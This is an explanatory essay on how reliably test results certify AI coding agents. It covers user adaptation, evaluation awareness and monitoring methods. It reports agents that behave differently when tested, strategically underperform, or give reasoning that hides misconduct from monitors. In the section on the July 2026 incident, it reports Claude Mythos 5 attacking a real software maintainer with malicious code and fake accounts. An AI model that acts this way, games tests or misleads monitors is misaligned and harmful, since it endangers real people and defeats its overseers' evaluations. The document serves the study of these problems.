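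Of 60,147 people, 1,816, or 3%, had a change in their records within 14 days. At that response rate, the model's loss on the population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the response rate for the other 0.29. A gap of 0.30 is large, given that a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. A larger sample would reduce only the 0.01, unless the share of people who respond also fell. If everyone outside the sample also reacts, then in the worst case the pilot's participants do what the model predicted and, after release, everyone else does the opposite.

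Rodemann and colleagues estimate the response rate in the population with a normal approximation, which gives an upper limit of zero if nobody in the pilot responds. The exact binomial bound is safer. If 6 of 200 randomly chosen pilot customers change what they submit, the company can be 99% confident that at most 7.1% of all customers would. Adding the original 2.3% gives an upper limit of 9.4% on the average failure rate over customers, with 98% confidence, even if the agent fails on everything submitted by customers who change. This assumes that the original test also sampled customers at random, and that customers react to a full release as they did to the pilot.

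### The certificate as a cause

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people tend to trust and use an AI system more when they judge it to be more accurate. A certificate is meant to affect that judgement. A customer who reads that the agent fails at most 2.3% of the time may let it work on the payment system, although none of the 200 tests involved one. The bound can still hold for tasks like those tested, but publishing it can lead customers to give the agent new tasks on which it fails more than 2.3% of the time.

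The damage can grow much faster than the failure rate. If 10% of use moves to tasks that the agent fails half the time, the failure rate roughly triples. If each of those failures also does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the expected damage rises about 23-fold. A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't capture this difference because it counts a broken payment system and a misplaced button as one failure each.

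The company could try to publish a figure that stays true after people have read it. In a hypothetical case, the share of use that moves to new tasks falls steadily from 10% if the published limit is 2.3% to zero if it is 10%. Publishing 2.3% then leads to a failure rate of up to 7.1%, so the statement becomes false. Publishing 5.3% moves about 6% of use and leads to a failure rate of at most 5.2%, so the statement remains true. But nobody knows the real response curve. If the company knows only how often the agent fails on the new tasks and that at most 10% of use will move to them, it has to publish 7.1%.

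### What users of coding agents do

People hand over different work as they get used to coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated market value of the average task rose by 27%.

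These increases add up to about 17 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the first and last months was at least about 0.17. By April, a certificate from October would have needed a correction of at least about 17 points, unless somebody knew how well the agent did the new work. The users and the models also changed during those months, so the figures don't show how much the same people adapted. Failures may not have increased, since success rates rose in sessions that produced code.

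*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a smaller dataset to compare employees' use of Claude Code in February and August 2025. The average complexity of tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, so logs from before they had the agent could not have included those tasks. Harder work matters for a certificate because Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, according to Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report.

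Users also change how closely they watch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. The researchers had replaced one command with an obviously dangerous one, and testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, but real users approve 97% of approval prompts.

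This weakens a certificate that relies on human review. Li and colleagues' method starts from full review, which is supposed to be safe but isn't when reviewers detect only 17% of dangerous commands. The decline in detection during a session does less harm than it might seem to, because the share of dangerous commands that get through rises only from about 83% to 95%.

Anthropic cited this experiment and other safety tests when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for most subscribers in August 2026. It also recommended the new mode for leaving agents to work for hours on large tasks. The safety result directly changed how people use the system, but through the developer's choice of default rather than through users reading a certificate.

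Small studies of delegation provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that a participant chose a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 with each successive task, or about 3.3 from the first of seven tasks to the last. The paper describes this result as exploratory because fatigue or practice could explain it. Participants in *DoubleAgents* (2025) rated their comfort with letting an agent plan at about 5 out of 7 before using it and about 6.5 afterwards. However, what people say they would delegate may not match what they actually delegate (*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 2025).

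Users can also distort the test itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which software developers submitted tasks and were randomly assigned to do each one with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's previous study wrote that he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. If the coding agent's evaluator let customers choose which reports to submit under similar rules, the 200 tests could leave out the work for which customers most rely on the agent.

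None of these studies varied whether people saw a certificate. They show that people quickly change how they use a system and often stop checking, but not how much a published failure rate would contribute to these changes.

### Responses that help

Users may also adapt in ways that make failures rarer. If the agent fails on every time-zone bug and on nothing else, and such bugs are 2.3% of reports, its failure rate is 2.3%. Customers who notice will start fixing these bugs by hand, and once they handle half of them themselves, the agent's failure rate falls to about 1.2%. Anthropic's employees said they preferred to delegate work that was easy to check or low-stakes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

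The best evidence for this view comes from *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026). People who had used Claude for at least six months brought it harder tasks, yet their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after further adjustments for factors such as the model and the country. So experience may more than make up for the harder work. But people who got poor results may have left before six months, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

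In theory, users' responses can also help. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives a generalization bound for yes-or-no predictions that change the data they are about. In its traffic example, the complexity of the set of models adds less to the bound than it would if drivers ignored the predictions.

But customers can only learn from failures they notice. A few visible errors can sharply reduce people's reliance on an AI system, even when it is better than the alternative. A fix that leaves a hidden security hole looks like a success, and a long run of apparent successes encourages customers to hand over more of the same work.

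An experiment could measure the size and direction of the response. The company would give the same version of the agent to two random groups of customers and show only one group the 2.3% limit. After several months, it would draw one task from each customer and have experts check the result without knowing which group the customer was in. If the certificate moves 10% of use to tasks on which the agent fails half the time, about 300 customers per group would usually be enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 2.3% to 7.1%. If it moves 5%, the company would need about 930 per group. Experts should also score how much harm each failure would do, because customers could move to riskier work without changing the failure rate.

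To measure the response to the agent itself, the company needs a third group that doesn't have it yet. It could privately run the agent on that group's reports and compare the failure rate with the rate for customers who have the agent but haven't seen the certificate. METR's experience suggests that the third group would be the hardest to recruit, since more and more developers refuse to do even half of their work without AI. The company could instead release the agent to customers in random order over several months, so that nobody has to give up a tool they already use.

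## When the system can tell a test from real use

Customers change which tasks the coding agent gets. The agent may also do the same task differently depending on whether it is a test. The 2.3% limit is based on the assumption that it doesn't. People rarely write this assumption down, because it is obviously true for most products. Timing a light bulb, for example, doesn't change how long it lasts. But the assumption can fail for products that react to their surroundings. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full emissions controls only during those tests.

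A coding agent examines its surroundings as part of its job. Suppose the evaluator draws the 200 reports so well that they match the tasks in use perfectly. Each test runs on a newly created machine with no internet access, no other users and no half-finished work, and the agent can see all of this. Let $\ell(z,s)$ be its expected loss on task $z$ when its surroundings give it the signals $s$. The test and real use then have different risks,

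$$R_{\text{test}}=\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{s\,|\,\text{test}}\big[\ell(z,s)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{use}}=\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{s\,|\,\text{use}}\big[\ell(z,s)\big].$$

Random sampling makes the tasks $z$ alike in testing and real use, but not the signals $s$. An agent that writes a proper fix on a new machine but only hides the error message on a busy one would pass every test, whether there were 200 or 200,000, and then fail every customer. Passing all 200 tests therefore supports an upper limit of 2.3% only on the failure rate *under test conditions*.

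The difference between testing and real use is strictly a task shift, since a task includes its conditions. But it is present from the first day of use, and further tests of the same kind will differ from real use in the same way. *Evaluation awareness* is behaviour that depends on signals correlated with being tested. A simple learned association is enough to produce it, although the name suggests a mind.

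### What a clean record can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what we can infer from such a system's test results. An *evaluation regime* $E$ is a finite test protocol that can produce only a finite set of *histories*, which are records of what the system saw and did. The system also receives a *signal* $z$, which can be anything it observes that correlates with the regime. A *hypothesis* $\theta$ specifies a policy $\pi_\theta(a\,|\,h,z)$, the probability that the system takes action $a$ after history $h$ with signal $z$. The policy covers every history and every signal, including those that no test produces.

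Two hypotheses are *behaviourally equivalent* under $E$ if each possible set of test results is as probable under one as under the other. The *indistinguishability set* consists of all hypotheses behaviourally equivalent to the true one.

The theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The policies can depend on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on everything the test covers but diverge elsewhere.

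Therefore, no test in this regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. Tests can at best narrow the possibilities to an indistinguishability set, meaning a set of hypotheses that predict the same test results.

The proof writes out the probability of a history in which the evaluator supplies inputs $o_i$ and the system responds with actions $a_i$:

$$P_\theta(h_t)=\int P(z\,|\,E)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(o_i\,|\,h_{i-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_i\,|\,h_{i-1},o_i,z)\,dz.$$

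The formula weights each signal $z$ by $P(z\,|\,E)$, its probability in a test. If a signal never occurs in tests, its weight is zero and the system's response to it drops out. The two hypotheses agree on all the remaining terms, so they give every test history the same probability. Repeating the test only produces more data from the same distribution.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third premise, which assumes that the system has such a twin. The theorem doesn't need the signal, since a finite test never covers every history. Without the signal, the 2.3% limit still holds, because random sampling limits how often the agent fails on untested reports even if the evaluator doesn't know the agent's whole policy. The signal threatens the limit because the evaluator never draws a task with the signals of real use.

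Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test, but only half the time in use. One policy avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. An evaluator applying the exact binomial bound to the second policy's test results would have certified, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.017%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave one way when its prompt announced a test and another way when it didn't, so real models can have such policies.

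### Accidental and strategic dependence

An agent may depend on test conditions by accident. Suppose the test machines have every software library installed, and the agent never learned to install a missing one. It will do well in the test and badly for customers whose machines lack a library. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility, and it is an ordinary failure to generalise.

Dependence is strategic if the agent uses the signal to serve different objectives in different settings. For example, if training rewarded fixes that pass automatic checks, the agent might work thoroughly wherever it finds signs of a checker and do the minimum elsewhere. The agent's behaviour has to depend on what it gains in each setting, but this doesn't require anything like human intent.

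Both kinds of agent can produce the same clean record, but they call for different remedies. Removing some libraries from the test machines will expose the fragile agent, but removing one sign of a checker may not expose the strategic agent, which can rely on another. The direction of the error also differs. A fragile agent may do better in use than in the test, for instance if the test machines lack a tool that most customers have. A strategic agent skews the result in whichever direction benefits it, and may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

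### Whether a badly behaved twin is likely

The theorem shows that an agent with a clean test record could still be a twin that behaves badly in use, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Suppose someone initially gives a 90% probability to an agent that always succeeds, 9% to one that fails 5% of tasks in both testing and use, and 1% to a twin that succeeds in every test and fails in use. Two hundred successes practically rule out the second agent, which raises the probability of the first to 98.9% and of the twin to 1.1%. The odds between those two stay at 90 to 1 however many tests the agent passes, so any estimate of those odds has to rest on other evidence.

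If developers train a model only in artificial settings, a twin that behaves well just in those settings earns the same reward as a model that behaves well everywhere, so the reward doesn't select against the twin. Training may still find the consistently well-behaved model first, because its policy is simpler than one that has to recognise tests and switch behaviour. This is less reassuring if the model has already learned to recognise tests for other reasons.

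In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions. According to Longterm Wiki, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The rise seems much too small to explain the fall, unless the model often recognised tests without showing signs the researchers could measure.

Researchers have also edited a model's reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker reports that covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted such remarks from another run. The effect was clear but partial. One possible explanation the speaker gives is that deleting the visible remarks doesn't remove the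 underlying awareness.

### Tests that look like use

The theorem's conclusion weakens as tests become more like real use. If the agent's signals are its only information about whether it is being tested, its failure rates in testing and in use can differ by at most the total variation distance between the signal distributions in the two settings. If the best possible detector using those signals correctly classifies a share $a$ of an equal mix of test and real sessions, this distance is $2a-1$.

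A detector that is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.05, at which the coding agent's limit is 7.3%, as with drift. At 60% the limit is 22%, at 75% it is 52%, and at 99% it excludes nothing. Santos-Grueiro states a similar bound in terms of $I$, the information that the signals carry about the regime, measured in natural units:

$$\text{TV}\le\sqrt{2I}.$$

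A yes-or-no cue that identifies the setting 60% of the time carries about 0.02 units of information, which gives a distance of 0.20, the same as in the detector calculation. Even a very weak cue can undermine a guarantee against rare catastrophes, because a detector that is right 50.05% of the time already gives the distance of 0.001 that weakened the one-in-a-million limit about a thousandfold.

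Removing every hint that a scenario is a test is hard. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified it by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Longterm Wiki describes work on tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Rewriting the scenarios lowered the estimated probability that a scenario was a test only from 90–98% to 80–90%.

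In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for coding agents, and models could not reliably tell its records from real deployment data. This is useful evidence because a certificate depends on whether the tested agent can tell the difference, not on whether an ideal detector could. But failing to find a working detector puts no upper limit on the distance between the test and deployment distributions, and a model that hid its ability to recognise tests would produce the same result.

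### How often models mention being tested

Leading models often generate text saying they might be in a test. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark did this at the highest rates the evaluator Apollo Research had seen. The model's reasoning mentioned Apollo and METR by name, and its output labeled scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged opportunities to misbehave.

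Such counts depend partly on how a model talks. In automated audits, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card (the developer's published report on the model), attributes the difference mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs that a model had done this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If the coding agent did so at the same rate and handled 10,000 real tasks a day, it would mistake about 76 of them for simulations.

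OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI advises reading the card's results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### The July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

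In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Axios reported in August that the researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

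Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out. They took the summary Mythos 5 was carrying forward when it was about to submit the malicious code, reworded misleading terms such as "persona", and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the responses to its commands. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

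With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a direct question is a recognisable kind of test. If an evaluator had certified Mythos 5 by asking it 200 questions about which attacks are acceptable, a good score would have been weak evidence of how it would behave during a long task.

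The second part of the study used 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with several runs per model. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
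| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

A certificate based on Opus 5.5's clean record would put the upper limit on its failure rate, at 99% confidence, at 1.5% if all 300 runs were independent and at 4.5% if runs of the same scenario always ended alike. Either limit would apply only to scenarios like these and only under test conditions.

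The test conditions may have affected these results a lot. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, considered this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop.

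For GPT-6 Astra, the 32% figure may instead be too high, because a model that believes its commands have no real effects may attack more readily than it would in use. But GPT-6 Astra's attacks were still outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had attacked real people while calling them simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

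### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem covers only what the evaluator can observe, so an evaluator who observes more than test scores can distinguish hypotheses that fit the same scores. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both delivered malicious code in 0% of runs. In Opus 5.5's written reasoning, the main reason for stopping was that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while in GPT-5.5's it was practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where there are fewer obstacles.

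A model's written reasoning can also mislead. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, the model's reasoning made its actions look justified, so Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm.

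A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 rarely raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation unprompted, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment evaluation. The question may have prompted the idea, so this doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while working.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for unspoken awareness more directly. Anthropic had an investigator with this access review transcripts of its automated audits, and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. That model scored 6 or more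 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

Suppose the coding agent's evaluator had the same tools and found that awareness had shaped the agent's choices in 43% of the 200 tests. Dropping those tests would leave 114 successes and a limit of 4.0%. But that limit would cover only the kinds of task on which the agent doesn't recognise a test, and only if the tools missed none of the affected tests.

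The evaluator would learn more by suppressing the agent's internal representation of being tested and running the 200 tests again. If failures appeared, the evaluator would have found a likely twin before any customer used it. If none appeared, the 2.3% limit would apply only to the altered agent. Extending it to real use would require assuming that the suppression blocked every route from the signals to the agent's choices and left the rest of its behaviour as it would be in use. Santos-Grueiro notes that linking internal features to robust good behaviour, rather than to shortcuts that work only in tests, is still an open problem. Researchers can at least check the suppression method by training twins on purpose and counting how many it exposes.

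## Guarantees that do not assume a fixed task distribution

No test of the coding agent can sample next year's tasks, and even on this year's tasks, the agent may behave differently in real use than in testing. Some guarantees do not assume a fixed task distribution, but each requires another assumption instead.

### Steering the error rate with feedback

Suppose the agent lists the files that might contain a bug, and an engineer searches only those. The agent makes an error if it leaves out the faulty file, and the company wants errors on about 10% of bugs. If past and future bugs are exchangeable, *conformal prediction* can achieve this by choosing the length of the lists from past results. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability and used feedback after every case instead. Their rule is

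$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is a working level that the rule keeps adjusting, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A higher working level makes the lists shorter. With $\alpha=0.1$ and their step size of 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

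If the level falls below 0, the agent lists every file and can't make an error. If it rises above 1, the agent lists none and has to make one. The level therefore never strays more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Its total movement is $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected and actual number of errors, so that difference can't keep growing:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

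If the level starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 bugs, the error rate is certain to be between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an adversary chose every bug. This guarantee doesn't assume a task distribution, but it requires the company to learn the right answer after every bug and to have a fallback that can't fail, which here is to list every file.

When Gibbs and Candès used the rule to predict ranges for stock-market volatility, it kept the error rate near 10% through the 2008 financial crisis. A version with a fixed level did much worse on several stocks, including Fannie Mae.

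The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it comes from the feedback alone. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that it holds even for random lists, since the proof only uses what happens at the two extremes. An agent that listed every file for nine of every ten bugs and no files for the tenth would be useless, but its error rate would be exactly 10%.

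The errors can also come at the worst time. Suppose customers first file 1,800 routine bugs, and the agent's top-ranked file is always the right one. The working level climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the lists shrink. Then the payment system breaks, and hundreds of unfamiliar bugs arrive. The agent can miss 223 of them in a row before the level falls below 0 and the agent lists every file again. If it does, all its errors happen during the outage, but its error rate over all 2,023 bugs is 11%, well within the guarantee.

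Later work limits errors over shorter periods. The 2021 paper could do this only under certain assumptions, including that the size of the shift was known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these assumptions, but a limit on the local error rate still requires assuming that this rate changes smoothly with the working level.

Holding the long-run error rate very close to its target has a drawback even when nothing shifts. Over a million bugs, a perfect predictor whose errors were independent would typically miss its target of 100,000 errors by about 300 either way. The feedback rule guarantees a gap of at most 181, so after a stretch with few errors it has to make errors more likely. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that whenever the permitted gap grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, any method's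 error probability has to stray further from the target than it otherwise would, even on i.i.d. data. A method whose permitted gap grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ can keep the long-run guarantee and still do about as well on i.i.d. data as ordinary conformal prediction.

A company could make the stricter promise that errors will never exceed 10% of the bugs so far. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, calculates how many extra files the agent must list to keep this promise. The first nine lists must contain every file, because a single error that early would break the promise. After that, the agent has to list extra files whenever it has nearly used up its quota of errors, even if the company knows exactly how the bugs are distributed. The total excess, measured at the worst moment in hindsight, grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the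 excess per bug becomes small. This promise doesn't prevent clusters of errors either. After 10,000 bugs without an error, the agent may miss 1,111 in a row.

### Certificates that a company can withdraw

A company can also leave the agent as it is and withdraw the certificate when the evidence no longer supports it. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated indefinitely. *Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the company can check the results after every task.

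One way to build such a method is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the agent's chance of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after $t$ tasks has

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which the gambler has to choose before seeing the result. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. If the company withdraws the certificate when the wealth reaches 100, the chance that it ever does so wrongly is at most 1%, even if it monitors the agent for decades.

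Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use this method in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* to monitor models whose data change in unknown ways. The tasks don't have to be independent or come from one distribution, but somebody has to check the outcomes, and the loss from any one task must have an upper limit.

The main weakness is that the alarm can come late. Let $\varepsilon$ be 2% and the stake 1.02, so that each failure doubles the gambler's wealth and each success reduces it by about 2%. If the agent fails on 4% of tasks from the start, the alarm takes about 580 checked tasks. If the agent fails on 2% of the first 10,000 tasks and then on 4%, the alarm takes about 8,600 tasks after the change, because the gambler's wealth has shrunk so much by then. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by basing the stakes on recent results, so that the gambler risks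 little while failures are rare. In one test, they monitored a classifier of satellite images over five years in which land use changed. The betting method kept false alarms under control but reacted later than a simple running average, which raised some alarms too early.

Some changes do too little harm to justify an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes raising one only when the risk in use exceeds the tested risk by more than a chosen tolerance. With the coding agent's 2.3% limit and a tolerance of two percentage points, the company would ignore any shift until the results showed an average failure rate above 4.3%.

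Betting can also improve the original certificate, because the evaluator no longer has to fix the number of tasks in advance. The evaluator can bet that the agent's failure rate is *below* 2.3% and issue the certificate when the wealth reaches 100. With the largest possible stake, this takes 200 successes, as before, but a single failure loses all the wealth. With half that stake, it takes about 400 successes, plus about 60 more for each failure. The certificate still covers future tasks only if their source stays the same. If the source can change, the method of Timans and colleagues can limit false alarms but can't guarantee that the risk will stay low.

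The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Conformal Selective Acting* proposes a method that requires positive evidence before a system may act. Its main example is a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its language model releases. An automatic checker marks the model's drafts, and for each of 15 confidence thresholds, a hypothetical gambler bets that the drafts passing that threshold have an error rate below 5%. The model may use only thresholds whose bet has succeeded, and if there are none, it gives no answer. Because the hospital retrains the model every week, one version of the method discards old evidence at set times and starts again.

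With high probability, the share of errors among released answers then always stays below 5% plus two allowances. The first covers chance and shrinks as the model releases more answers. The second covers drift since the evidence was last discarded. It must be at least as large as the real drift, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption about how fast things change. In the paper's experiments, this was the only one of ten methods that met its guarantee and kept answering on every benchmark. The guarantee covers only errors that the automatic checker can detect.

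*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves that a monitor able to permanently revoke a certificate can limit the number of failures in excess of a chosen reference rate to roughly the square root of the number of tasks.

### Asking for help on unfamiliar tasks

An alarm triggered by failures comes too late if the first failure deletes a customer's database. Benjamin Plaut and other researchers study systems that recognise unfamiliar tasks and ask for help before acting. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let an agent either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of these probabilities.

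Online learning usually aims for an average regret per task that approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that this allows any number of irreparable errors, as long as they become rarer. They want the agent's *total* risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero.

An agent can't achieve this by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing the agent has seen reveals which is which. The agent can find out only by trying an action, and it can't undo that choice.

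Access to a mentor isn't enough either. Theorem 4.1 in the 2024 paper states that if the share of tasks on which an agent asks for help approaches zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor never causes one. This is true even if the tasks are i.i.d. and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the possible tasks into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million tasks, and on average one in 40,000 wrong actions causes a catastrophe. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns the safe action for at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If half its guesses are wrong, it will act wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

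To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor would take on one task is nearly as safe on a similar task. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ on task $s$, and $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's choice, the condition is

$$|\mu(s,\pi(s))-\mu(s,\pi(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The negative theorem's example also satisfies this condition, so the guarantee needs a second assumption, that the mentor follows a fairly simple rule. If an adversary can choose any task, the set of possible rules must have finite Littlestone dimension. If the adversary can only increase a task's probability by up to a fixed factor, finite VC dimension is enough.

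Their agent learns to imitate the mentor but asks for help when a task is too far from every task on which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Imitation keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of tasks $T$ grows, both the extra risk and the share of tasks that need help approach zero. The agent in the 2025 paper needs to ask for help less often, but the bound on its extra risk is slightly weaker. The paper also extends the result to settings where actions permanently change what the agent will face next, showing that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while gradually asking for less help.

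The cost is high. If $n$ numbers describe a task, the number of requests for help in the 2025 paper grows like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

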